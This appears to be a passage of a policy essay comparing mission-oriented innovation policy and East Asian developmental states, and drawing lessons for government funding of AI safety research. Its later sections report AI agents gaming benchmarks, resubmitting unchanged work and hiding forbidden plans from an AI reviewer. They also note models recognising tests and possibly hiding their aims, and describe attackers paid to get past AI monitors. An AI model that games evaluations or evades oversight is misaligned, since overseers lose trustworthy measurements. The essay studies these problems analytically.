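Missions are hard to run because many organisations must agree on a plan and keep to it. The OECD therefore recommends them mainly for "wicked" problems, which are complex, uncertain and contested, and which existing policies have failed to solve. It does not recommend them for general aims such as strengthening a country's research system. For a single technology, it prefers a high-risk research programme modelled on DARPA. In its example, building an economy that runs on clean hydrogen could be a mission, but inventing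 a new fuel cell would not need one.

This is nearly the opposite of the advice from Mowery and his colleagues, who thought the Apollo model suited a single technology but not a complex social problem. The two positions are compatible because the OECD means missions in the newer sense. In AI safety, a technique for detecting deception in a model is like the fuel cell. Getting every developer to deploy only systems that people can reliably correct is more like the hydrogen economy, because it would involve standards, testing, law and commercial incentives as well as research.

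The OECD also offers a test for governments considering a mission. The criteria include whether the problem is within the partners' authority, whether political support extends beyond one party, and whether the goal is specific enough to tell when it has been reached. AI safety is complex and uncertain enough to qualify. The authority criterion is harder to meet, particularly for countries such as Britain, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain can fund alignment research by itself, but it has limited means of making a company in California use the results. Political support may not last either, and the American institute has had three names in three years.

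Many missions fall short of Mazzucato's criteria. Fewer than 40% of the net-zero missions the OECD examined had concrete, measurable targets. Some managers told the OECD that negotiating targets took a lot of time, for instance when they had to define a "net zero city". The OECD now accepts that a mission can start with agreed objectives and imperfect targets, as long as it has a good plan. This concession is sensible, though it makes failure harder to recognise. It matters for AI safety because targets there may be even harder to define.

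### Why missions stay in research ministries

A study of about 100 climate missions found a more serious problem, which the OECD calls the "STI trap" (for science, technology and innovation). The OECD's *Enlisting actors, programmes and budgets from science, technology and innovation and beyond* explains that research and innovation authorities started most of these missions, still led them, and paid for them almost entirely from research budgets. The missions improved on earlier research policy but did too little about the regulations and habits that kept people from using new technology.

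This happens because a research ministry can announce a mission and fund projects without asking anyone's permission, but it needs other ministries to change building rules or electricity prices. Those ministries have their own goals and may see no reason to spend their budgets on someone else's programme. One mission manager told the OECD that the trap was "alive and kicking".

The OECD suggests giving the lead to the ministry responsible for the problem, to the prime minister's office, or to a new agency with wide powers. It also suggests pooling money from several ministries and using public procurement to create a market. All of these options have drawbacks. Ministries may lose interest in a mission that the prime minister's office controls, and agencies that have only ever run calls for proposals would need new skills before they could lead a mission.

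AI safety institutes could easily have the same problem, because they cannot regulate. If UK AISI found a much better way to stop models from helping with biological attacks, it could publish and recommend the method, but other parts of government would decide whether to require it by law or when buying AI for hospitals. An institute can do excellent research for years without the rest of government adopting what it recommends.

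### The case against moonshots

Henrekson and colleagues are sceptical of missions in general. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* summarises the lessons of their volume of theoretical arguments and case studies by economists and other scholars. The main objections are about what governments know, what officials and companies gain, and who ends up in control.

The War on Cancer illustrates the first of these. President Nixon launched it in 1971, with many references to the Moon landing, and its supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But scientists then knew little about how cancer works in the cell. Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer research institute at Columbia University, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". The programme did contribute to substantial advances in basic research, but it was a mistake to promise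 a cure by a set date when nobody knew how to find one.

This is probably the objection AI safety researchers should take most seriously. Kennedy's engineers had a great deal to invent, but they understood the physics of reaching the Moon. Alignment researchers have no comparable understanding of AI systems' goals, so a promise to solve alignment by 2030 would resemble Nixon's programme more than Kennedy's. The objection is much weaker against a mission to build a better sandbox, because engineers can write down what the sandbox must do.

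The argument about incentives is that politicians get good publicity when they launch a mission, while the results arrive much later. The agencies in charge then have reasons to describe their own work favourably. A review of 49 missions in the volume found that researchers had judged about a third to be successes, but none of those judgements accounted for actual costs or what else the money could have achieved. The success stories are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, though this doesn't show that the missions failed.

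Capture happens when the groups that a programme pays or affects come to control it. Henrekson and colleagues report the view that researchers looking for viral causes of cancer took a large share of the War on Cancer's budget, and argue that commercial interests favoured cures over prevention. Ergas thought capture most likely when decisions were highly centralised, because a few officials and a few large firms then come to depend on each other. Decentralisation does not fully prevent capture. American agricultural research was very decentralised, but according to Mowery and colleagues, local producers still pushed it towards their own short-term concerns.

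AI safety has the structure that worried Ergas, since there are only a few frontier developers and officials need them for expertise and access to models. Companies could influence the research without corrupting anyone, by giving more help to projects that improve their existing methods than to projects that might show those methods to be inadequate.

### The strongest case study and the defenders' answer

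The volume's best case study is about homelessness in the United States. In 2010 the federal government published a plan to end veteran and long-term homelessness within five years, and family homelessness within ten. Both parties supported the plan, and there was good evidence for its method, Housing First, which gives people a permanent home without first requiring them to find work or stop drinking. In trials in New York, long-term homeless people who received this help were much more likely to stay housed.

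Federal spending more than doubled, but total homelessness fell by only 9%, and the government met none of its original goals. Homelessness among veterans fell by about half. Long-term homelessness, for which the evidence supporting Housing First had been strongest, rose by roughly 30% between 2010 and 2022. The trials had shown that Housing First kept individuals in their homes, but not that using it everywhere would reduce the number of homeless people in a city. Officials had also scored grant applications in its favour, so other approaches lost funding and it became harder to discover whether any of them worked better.

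Supporters of the policy read the evidence differently. The US housing department (HUD) maintains in *Housing First Works* (2023) that the method keeps people housed, and notes that homelessness is worst where affordable housing is scarcest. UCSF's *What Would It Take to End Homelessness in the United States?* attributes the failure of most plans partly to insufficient resources and to causes that homelessness services do not control. Both sides could be largely right, because a method can work for the people who receive it while high rents make other people homeless. If so, the mission failed partly because the officials in charge could pay for housing but could do little about its supply, which is a version of the OECD's trap.

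An AI safety programme could fail in the same way. Its researchers might show that a training method makes one company's model more honest, and its officials might then give that method most of their grants. They would still not know whether it worked on other models, and they could not control the competition that leads companies to release systems quickly. Geoffrey Irving's argument for many independent groups with different strategies partly addresses this danger.

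Mazzucato has accepted part of the critics' case. In her 2021 book *Mission Economy*, she writes that "Nelson was right" that social problems are more complex than a Moon landing and concludes that they need broader missions covering the whole economy. Henrekson and colleagues reply that reforming many sectors at once is harder still. Mazzucato also rejects the assumption that officials mainly serve themselves, saying that its proponents offered no evidence for it. When an earlier book of criticism appeared in 2022, she wrote on social media that it attacked a "strawman". The OECD responds similarly to the 2024 volume, saying that complaints about governments picking winners hardly fit missions in practice.

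The OECD is right that many missions leave room for different solutions, and Henrekson and colleagues admit that their three historical cases cannot support general conclusions. But the American government also promised local solutions in its homelessness plan, and the grant rules then favoured one method. A government's description of a mission is therefore poor evidence of how open the mission is, and the rules for awarding money are a better guide.

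The two sides disagree even about a mission that met its target. Sweden set out in 1965 to build a million homes in ten years and built 1,006,000. In a report, Mazzucato and her co-authors call the programme broadly successful, while Henrekson and colleagues point to poor construction and about 20,000 flats that stood empty in the early 1970s.

Diane Coyle, an economist who contributed to the 2024 volume, takes a more moderate position than its editors. She thinks the best reason for a mission is to coordinate public and private bodies that cannot easily coordinate themselves, and that each mission needs a specific problem to solve. This would justify a mission on AI safety if, for example, developers were willing to adopt a costly safeguard only when their competitors did too. If the only obstacle is that nobody has invented the safeguard, a well-run research programme would be enough.

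## The developmental state: how some governments steered industry

Officials who run missions often have little power over anyone outside the research system. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan after the Second World War, officials had far more influence over private companies. Social scientists call such countries developmental states, meaning states that use a capable, partly insulated bureaucracy to steer their economies towards chosen industries. The theory is mostly about manufacturing rather than research, but it explains in detail how a government can get companies to do things they would not otherwise do.

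Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all grew very fast. According to Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990), between 1962 and 1986 Japan rose from the 30th richest country per person to the 11th, Taiwan from 85th to 38th and South Korea from 99th to 44th. Most economists at the time credited free markets, or governments that did little more than correct market failures. A smaller group of scholars thought that officials had changed what companies invested in.

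### What the theory says

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson set out the theory of the developmental state in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In extracts published by UMass Boston, he contrasts developmental states with regulatory ones. A regulatory state such as the United States sets the rules of competition, whereas a developmental state decides which industries the country ought to have and acts on that decision. Johnson also distinguishes Japan from the Soviet Union, where planning had become an end in itself. Japanese officials used planning as a means to growth and kept private companies and markets.

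MITI was a "pilot agency", a single body that leads economic policy. In passages that Yang quotes in *Notes on Japanese Political Economy*, Johnson says such an agency should choose industries, find the best way to develop them quickly, and supervise competition among the firms. It should be small and recruit the country's most talented people. In his model, politicians "reign" while bureaucrats "rule". The legislature protects officials from interest groups and intervenes only when the officials go too far. Johnson compared this to the way Congress treated the Manhattan Project. He thought the American equivalent of MITI was the Department of Defense, not Commerce.

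Officials in this model do not need to foresee everything. Johnson's later chapter, *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (1987), gives the example of East Asia's wig exports. No official had thought of wigs, but entrepreneurs discovered the market once the state had created the conditions for exporting.

In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that subsidies worked better in South Korea than in most poor countries because the state disciplined the businesses it supported. Many governments controlled their workers, but few controlled the companies they subsidized. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) reports that firms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had to meet performance standards in return for subsidies, while less successful countries gave subsidies without such conditions.

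Wade thought Johnson's account was "not much of a theory" because it described institutions without showing that their policies changed anything. He proposed asking whether a government leads the market or follows it, and how much difference it makes. For example, a government is following if it agrees to help a chipmaker with a memory chip the firm already plans to make. It is leading if officials propose a project, private firms refuse, and the state builds it through a public enterprise. Following is "small" when firms would have done the same anyway, and leading is "small" when the government gives its idea too little support to matter.

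The same distinction is useful for AI safety. A government that pays a frontier developer to improve a monitoring system it was already building is a small follower. One that publishes a list of neglected problems but offers no money or computing power is a small leader.

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India to understand how officials could work closely with companies without serving them. He used "embedded autonomy" for a bureaucracy that has close ties to industry yet can set its own goals. The autonomy comes from competitive recruitment and long careers, which make officials loyal to their agency. Without it, officials who have close ties to industry end up working for it. Officials still need those ties to learn what firms can do before making plans, and to help persuade firms to do it.

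Evans also noticed that success weakens the arrangement, because the firms a state has helped eventually grow large enough not to need its support. Frontier AI developers grew that large with little help from any industry ministry, so a government that wants to influence them starts with much less power than Korean officials had in the 1960s.

### How South Korea did it

The clearest example is South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive, which lasted from 1973 to 1979. It began with a military problem. President Nixon announced in 1969 that America's Asian allies should be mainly responsible for their own defence, and he soon withdrew a third of the American soldiers in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a 1961 coup, wanted a domestic arms industry, but Korean factories could not yet make good enough materials and components.

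The Korean government first chose which industries to promote, settling on steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. According to Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), it chose them mainly because they supplied what weapons makers needed, and because they were within Korea's technical reach and could grow large by exporting. Officials also copied parts of a Japanese plan from 1958. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank had blocked a Korean steel mill, and the World Bank saw no comparative advantage for Korea in making steel.

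The Korean government got most of its power over industry from controlling credit. It had nationalised the commercial banks in 1961, and about half of all domestic credit was "policy loans", with interest rates some five percentage points below normal. Firms also needed official approval to borrow abroad. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, collected records of these foreign loans from the national archives. Because the state guaranteed the loans, firms paid a real interest rate of about 1%, while unofficial lenders in Korea charged 30–40% when inflation was roughly 14.5%. Between 1973 and 1979 manufacturers borrowed $18.7 billion this way (in 2015 dollars), equal to 17% of Korea's 1972 GDP. Only 9% of the firms in the data received any of these loans.

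In return, the government wanted exports. When Park announced the drive, he set a target of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*. He also chaired regular meetings where ministers and business leaders compared sales with targets, so firms could expect him to find out if they fell behind.

The last step was withdrawing support. Chibber (1999) writes in *Building a Developmental State* that if a firm ignored the government's wishes, banks might refuse it credit or decline to renew its loans, tax inspectors might study its returns, and its electricity might suddenly stop. Losing credit was a serious threat because Korean firms financed about 80% of their assets with loans, according to Johnson.

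Withdrawing support from a firm is easier than ending a whole programme. The Korean drive ended because Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979, and the new government then dismantled the special loan rates and tax breaks. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that officials could punish a disappointing company, but not that they would have abandoned a disappointing industry.

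Chibber broadly accepts Amsden's account but thinks other scholars exaggerate the state's power in another way. Korean officials could coerce individual firms but could not impose a strategy on business as a whole. Companies chose to export in the 1960s after alliances with Japanese firms gave them access to foreign markets. Exporting then gave the state its leverage over individual firms. If Chibber is right, even Park's government needed willing companies before it could discipline them. A government funding AI safety could similarly set strict terms for groups that depend on its grants, but it would struggle to impose a research strategy on developers that raise billions from private investors.

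South Korea was also a dictatorship that outlawed strikes. Johnson considered some authoritarianism normal in developmental states, since it gave officials stability and limited other demands on the budget. This authoritarianism is a strong reason not to copy the whole model. But Wade points out that Austria and Switzerland combined democracy with organised bargaining between the state and interest groups. Amsden saw Korea's freer elections of the late 1980s as evidence that heavy government intervention was compatible with democracy.

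### Evidence that the drive worked

Fast growth after a policy does not show that the policy caused it. Earlier studies found little or no link between the industries that East Asian governments supported and the ones that did well, and some found a negative one. Lane returned to the question with industry data from 1967 to 1986. He compared the industries that the drive targeted with other manufacturing industries, before and after 1973. In simplified form, his model is:

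*log output = industry effect + year effect + βₜ × targeted + other factors*

The industry effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, such as steel always being larger than toys. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all manufacturers, such as an oil crisis. "Targeted" is 1 for a chosen industry and 0 for any other. βₜ measures how much the gap between the two groups in year *t* differed from the gap in 1972. The values before 1973 show whether the chosen industries were already pulling ahead.

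Targeted industries expanded their output by over 100% relative to the others, and their labour productivity became more than 15% higher. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. Industries that bought their products also grew, and Lane found no sign that investment elsewhere had fallen. Some of the benefits appeared only after 1979, so an early evaluation would have missed them.

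Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms for much longer. The government might have lent to firms that would have succeeded anyway, so they made use of the drive's focus on nine south-eastern regions as well as particular industries. They measured how much firms in the targeted industries outperformed other firms in those regions, and compared this with the same gap elsewhere. Doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s raised its sales growth between 1982 and 2009 by 8.3 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. They estimate that without the drive South Korea's welfare would have been 3–4% lower, mostly because firms would have had less chance to learn by producing.

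The long-run estimate is less certain than the short description suggests. Once Choi and Levchenko allowed for effects on neighbouring firms, region and industry together predicted credit rather weakly, although statistical tests designed for this problem still found an effect. Kim, Lee and Shin's study of individual factories, which NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* discusses alongside Choi and Levchenko's work, found that the drive worsened misallocation, meaning that some factories used resources that others could have used better. Choi and Levchenko include this waste in their calculation and still find that the benefits were larger.

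The drive probably helped South Korea, partly because its firms could not otherwise borrow enough to reach an efficient size. Frontier AI developers do not have that problem, but small independent safety groups may, particularly when they need computing power. This is another reason to expect public support to achieve more when it goes to these groups.

### Catching up with a known frontier

The most serious objection to using this theory for research is that the developmental states already knew what they were trying to build. In Wade's summary of Johnson's model, officials derive their goals by comparing their country with more advanced economies. Korean planners could study Japan, and Japanese planners could study the United States. Korean planners still had to decide whether Korea could make steel cheaply, but nobody doubted that steel mills were possible. Amsden even said that learners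 "by definition do not innovate", though she thought learning took a lot of creativity.

A state directing alignment research has no more advanced country to copy, so the best test of the objection is a project in which MITI tried to go beyond the technological frontier.

In 1982 MITI started the Fifth Generation computer project, planned to last ten years. The ministry wanted machines that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages, as well as calculate. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with researchers lent by Japan's main computer companies. Fuchi's team chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The team planned special hardware with many processors doing this at once, and aimed for at least 100 million logical steps a second.

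The project alarmed other countries. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry, and Johnson cited their book for an "unambiguous example" of MITI's targeting.

By 1992 the government had spent more than $400 million. ICOT had built working parallel computers, some with hundreds of processors, reached the speed it wanted, and trained many young researchers. But the machines could not understand language or reason about everyday matters in the way its founders had hoped, and Japanese computer companies did not want to sell them. Ordinary processors had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that there was little reason to buy special hardware. As Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* that June, the government offered to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners.

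In an earlier project, from 1976 to 1980, MITI brought five computer companies together to improve the manufacture of memory chips and paid about two-fifths of the cost. Japanese firms then took a large share of the world market. They knew roughly what they had to match, since IBM was ahead of them, and they needed better chips for their own products. MITI did much worse, working with many of the same companies, when it later had to guess what computers should become.

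Two projects are not enough to prove the objection, especially as they differed in other ways. The companies wanted the results of the chip project and were much less interested in logic machines. MITI also chose a method, not just a problem. If it had funded several approaches to language and reasoning, including systems that learn from data, it might still have missed its goals by 1992, but it would have depended less on logic programming. For AI safety, the danger of committing to one method is a more useful warning than a general rule that governments can't direct research at the frontier. A state could ask for ways to detect deception in a model without requiring that they work by reading the model's internal activity.

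The objection is weaker for work that resembles catching up. A country that sets up its first AI testing institute can copy methods and recruit people from UK AISI. Chip security and the testing of secure software also have long histories outside AI. Korea itself relied more on companies' own research as it approached the frontier. Amsden reports that the government improved its tax incentives and that the number of central company laboratories rose from 3 in 1967 to 138 in 1984.

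### A result that is hard to fake

Exports also helped Korean officials judge how well subsidized companies were doing. A company that wants to keep its subsidy has every reason to exaggerate its performance, and officials often know too little to notice. But a foreign shipping company had no reason to buy a bad Korean ship to please a ministry in Seoul. Officials could therefore learn something about price and quality from export sales, which came often enough to guide the next loan. Firms could cheat to some extent by selling abroad at a loss and charging more at home, but this cost them money.

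Other economists give exports a similar role. Cherif and Hasanov's *Industrial Policy, Asian Miracle Style* (2025) attributes the success of the East Asian economies to a focus on sophisticated exports, combined with fierce competition at home and holding firms accountable for the support they received. Conversable Economist's *IMF Lessons about Industrial Policy* (2025) criticises American industrial policy because it sets few benchmarks and rarely carries a threat to end support when firms miss them.

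A benchmark is not enough by itself. The Fifth Generation project met its benchmark for logical steps per second but did not produce a computer that many people wanted. Safety research needs a test in which higher scores are linked to greater safety and the judge has nothing to gain from passing bad work.

The closest equivalent to a foreign customer is probably a paid attacker. Suppose a government funds ten groups to build monitors that stop AI agents from doing harm, and pays a separate team £5,000 for every harmful action it gets past a monitor. After six months, officials end the grants of the two groups whose monitors let the most attacks through. The officials would also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that blocks everything is very hard to get past but useless. Even then, a good result would show only that these attackers had failed, and a future AI system might be better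 at evading the monitors.

For interpretability, one team could secretly train a flaw into a model and ask others to find it. The judge knows what the flaw is, so a plausible but wrong explanation would get no credit. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose during normal training. A public set of test questions would be worse, since researchers could tune their methods to the questions and some models can detect when they are being tested.

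Adoption by developers seems to be the closest equivalent to a sale. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's use of monitoring systems is some evidence that AI control is useful. But a developer may choose a method because it is cheap or makes a product more reliable, and if a government judged all public research by adoption, it would penalize work on the problems that companies neglect.

Officials would learn little within a year from any of these tests about a theory of how AI systems come to have goals. If officials made every grant depend on quick, measurable results, researchers would sensibly move to problems that produce them. Korean-style discipline therefore suits monitors, sandboxes and safeguards much better than basic alignment research, where a funder has to rely more on expert judgement.

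### The American network

The sociologist Fred Block argued in *Swimming Against the Current* (2008) that the United States had its own developmental state, though few people recognised it. American politicians usually said that government should leave technology to the market, while agencies such as DARPA, the energy department and the NIH were paying for a great deal of its development. Block called this a developmental network state, in contrast to the centralised kind that Johnson described. Instead of a pilot agency, it has many small offices that fund promising groups, introduce researchers to one another and to companies, and help new products reach the market. Some programmes also accept ideas that officials had not thought of.

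Block and Matthew Keller looked for this network among the winners of *R&D Magazine*'s annual awards for the hundred best innovations. In 2006, 77 of the 88 American winners had received federal support. Public money was very common among successful innovators, but they might have succeeded without it.

Erica Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) examines how officials chose a direction at the DARPA office that funds microelectronics research. The office's programme managers talked constantly to researchers and looked for ideas that were appearing in several places at once. They brought together the researchers working on those ideas, funded competing versions of the technology, and gave it credibility with companies and other funders. The managers influenced the direction of research, but they got much of their information about where it could go from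 the researchers.

This partly answers the catch-up objection, because officials who can recognise a promising idea early don't need a foreign country to copy. In AI safety, a manager might notice that specialists in chip security, cryptography and machine learning were each working on part of the same problem, and pay them to work on it together. Funding rival methods would also reduce the risk of repeating the Fifth Generation project's bet on logic.

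Government direction would not remove the risk that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem. DARPA answered Japan's Fifth Generation project with its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme helped to advance parallel computing but, like the Fifth Generation project, did not produce the machine intelligence its founders had promised.

Hidden networks have political weaknesses too. Block pointed out that voters are unlikely to defend programmes they have never heard of, so funding can easily disappear, and that agencies may duplicate each other's work when no one coordinates them. Programme managers in AI face another difficulty, because the most useful people to connect often work for frontier developers. Even a manager who brings together only university researchers may need a developer's permission to try out their method.

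## Clear goals: whether AI safety can be stated as a target

Korean officials could judge a shipyard by whether foreign customers bought its ships. Governments that fund AI safety research seldom have a comparable sign of success. Mazzucato's criteria for a mission include a measurable target and a date, but a goal can have both and still be unclear. MITI's Fifth Generation project had both, and its computers reached the target speed but did not do what that speed was meant to make possible.

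A goal is clear if people who disagree about how to reach it can still agree on whether someone has reached it. In 1961 and 1962 NASA's engineers argued about whether to fly straight to the Moon or send down a separate lander from lunar orbit, but all of them would have counted an astronaut standing on the surface as success. "Make AI safe" is not clear in this sense, because one researcher might be satisfied with a model that refuses every dangerous request, while another would still worry that it was hiding its aims.

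### Nelson's question and three rules

The economist Richard Nelson, who with Mowery and Martin warned against copying Apollo to stop climate change, had worked on this problem since the 1970s. His book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) asks why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve problems such as bad schools and crime in its poorest city neighbourhoods. Nelson thought politics, which many people blamed, was only part of the reason. Another part was that engineers already knew a great deal about rockets, while nobody knew a reliable way to improve a failing school.

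In *Three rules for technological fixes*, a 2008 article in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson suggested how to tell when research can fix a social problem:

1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

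Vaccines do well on all three. A vaccine works through the body's immune system, so it protects people even where the clinics are badly run. Doctors can count cases of the disease, and they have an established method to improve on. Teaching children to read is much harder to improve through research, because the result depends on the teacher, the pupils and the school, and educators disagree about what good results look like. Sarewitz and Nelson did not want governments to abandon research on such problems, but they thought its supporters should not promise a quick solution.

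The rules are generalisations from history, and research sometimes creates a technical core where none existed. They are still useful for AI safety because they lead to very different conclusions for different parts of the field.

### A failure that researchers can measure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, such as one who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training that removes this tendency changes the model itself, so the fix applies wherever the model is used, as the first rule requires. Researchers can test a model on thousands of such questions and count how often it gives in. They also have standard training methods to build on.

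Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception and making claims a source does not support. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small open model. Each agent read earlier work, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring, then tried again.

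The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root that matches the number of benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one of the tests.

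The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly worked in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Most agents working on the same failure settled on the same approach. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One would expect such agreement where a technical core already exists.

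Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. For a government, a more useful finding is that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction, so expert advice about where to begin added little once the benchmarks existed.

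It was also cheap. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model fees at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost under $1,000, excluding the computing power for training. If other measurable failures are similar, a state will get little from large grants to reduce failure rates that public benchmarks already track. It would do better to fund new benchmarks, because agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

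### How a measured target gets gamed

A benchmark is useful only while raising the score requires fixing the problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, and it applies to research targets in at least two ways.

The milder one involves luck. Suppose that

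*measured improvement = true improvement + error*

and a funder picks the method with the highest measured improvement. The winner will usually be a good method that was also lucky. Under standard statistical assumptions, the true part of its lead over the average method is

*expected true lead = measured lead × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))*

where V is how much each part varies between methods. If true quality and error vary equally, a method that scores 20 points above average is probably only 10 points better. The more methods a funder compares, the luckier the winner is likely to be.

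Researchers can also raise the score on purpose without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Neither the copying nor the hiding produced a leading method, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

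The model under test can also distort the measurement. DARPA's AI Forge report acknowledges that capable agents can "game" a benchmark once they learn that they are being tested. A programme that rewarded good test results might therefore produce models that are better at recognising tests.

Human judges do not remove the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why training AI systems to do research based on people's approval makes their work convincing faster than it makes it correct. Reviewers mark down the errors they notice, so training removes those errors and leaves the ones that reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Irving, work at UK AISI.

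Human organisations respond to targets too. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, is changing how it evaluates its laboratories. In its announcement, published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, the department warns that narrow measures of activity can lead organisations to report volume instead of results. A safety programme that counted papers or completed evaluations would risk the same problem.

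Using several benchmarks is a good defence. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Secret tests also help, but they become less reliable once researchers use the results to choose methods. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which methods to examine further, so they needed the automated auditor as a fresh test. A government therefore has to keep paying for new tests, preferably from people who gain nothing when the researchers pass.

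### Interpretability and systems more capable than people

Interpretability satisfies the three rules less well. An explanation of a model's behaviour does not make the model safer until someone acts on it, so it resembles a medical diagnosis more than a vaccine. Researchers can test a specific claim, such as that a certain internal pattern causes a model to refuse requests, by removing the pattern and seeing whether the refusals stop. Agreeing on whether a model has become "understandable" is much harder, because an engineer and a military commander need different explanations. DARPA warns that automated methods could produce fluent explanations that are wrong. It also says that current methods do not scale and still depend on experts analysing each case, which suggests that the field does not yet have a standard technical core.

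Aligning systems more capable than people is the hardest case. A solution might satisfy the first rule, because developers could build it into every copy of a model. But Bowkis and colleagues argue in detail that nobody could easily tell whether it had worked. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. The crucial judgement in alignment is fuzzy, because developers must decide before deploying a new system how likely it is to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. Since they cannot test it where it could do serious harm, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and signals from inside the system, and then judge how much that evidence reveals.

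Combining the substitutes is difficult too. If three tests each pass a dangerous model one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the model passes all three one time in a thousand. If the tests all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, it passes all three one time in ten. A risk estimate that assumed independence would then be too low by a factor of 100, even though the error rate for each test was correct.

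Physicists have often recovered from mistaken ideas by doing more experiments. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because the experiment that reveals the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. This is a serious argument against setting a date for solving alignment, though it applies less to today's models, whose failures people can often see and correct.

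### How well experts agree

Where a funder can't measure anything reliably, it has to depend on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well experts agree about which AI safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

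When two proposals answered the same question, a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher was strongly confident after discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time even on these relatively easy cases. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance.

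A real grant panel could probably do better. The researchers had 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes each. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The same model had also written all the proposals, so the differences in quality may have been small.

Disagreement about proposals doesn't prove that a goal is unclear, either. Some of the researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, as NASA's engineers did even though their goal was clear. NASA could eventually settle the argument with a flight, but a panel that funds the wrong approach to aligning very capable systems may never get a result that shows the mistake. This makes it risky to fund only the proposals that a single panel likes best, and it supports Irving's case for backing many groups with different strategies.

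### AI Forge

AI Forge has goals of both kinds. It began with a sentence in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack, in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). In January 2026 its organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. In June DARPA published the resulting report, which has 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas.

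The interpretability challenges include finding the causes of a model's behaviour and tracing failures that develop over long tasks. The control challenges deal with keeping AI systems within their operators' instructions and correcting them when they deviate. The robustness challenges deal with attackers who poison training data, manipulate groups of agents or keep adapting to a system's defences. DARPA chose these problems on the grounds that companies neglect work with no immediate commercial payoff, which is also the reason Kraprayoon gave for public direction. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), puts it more strongly: "The market will not solve this organically."

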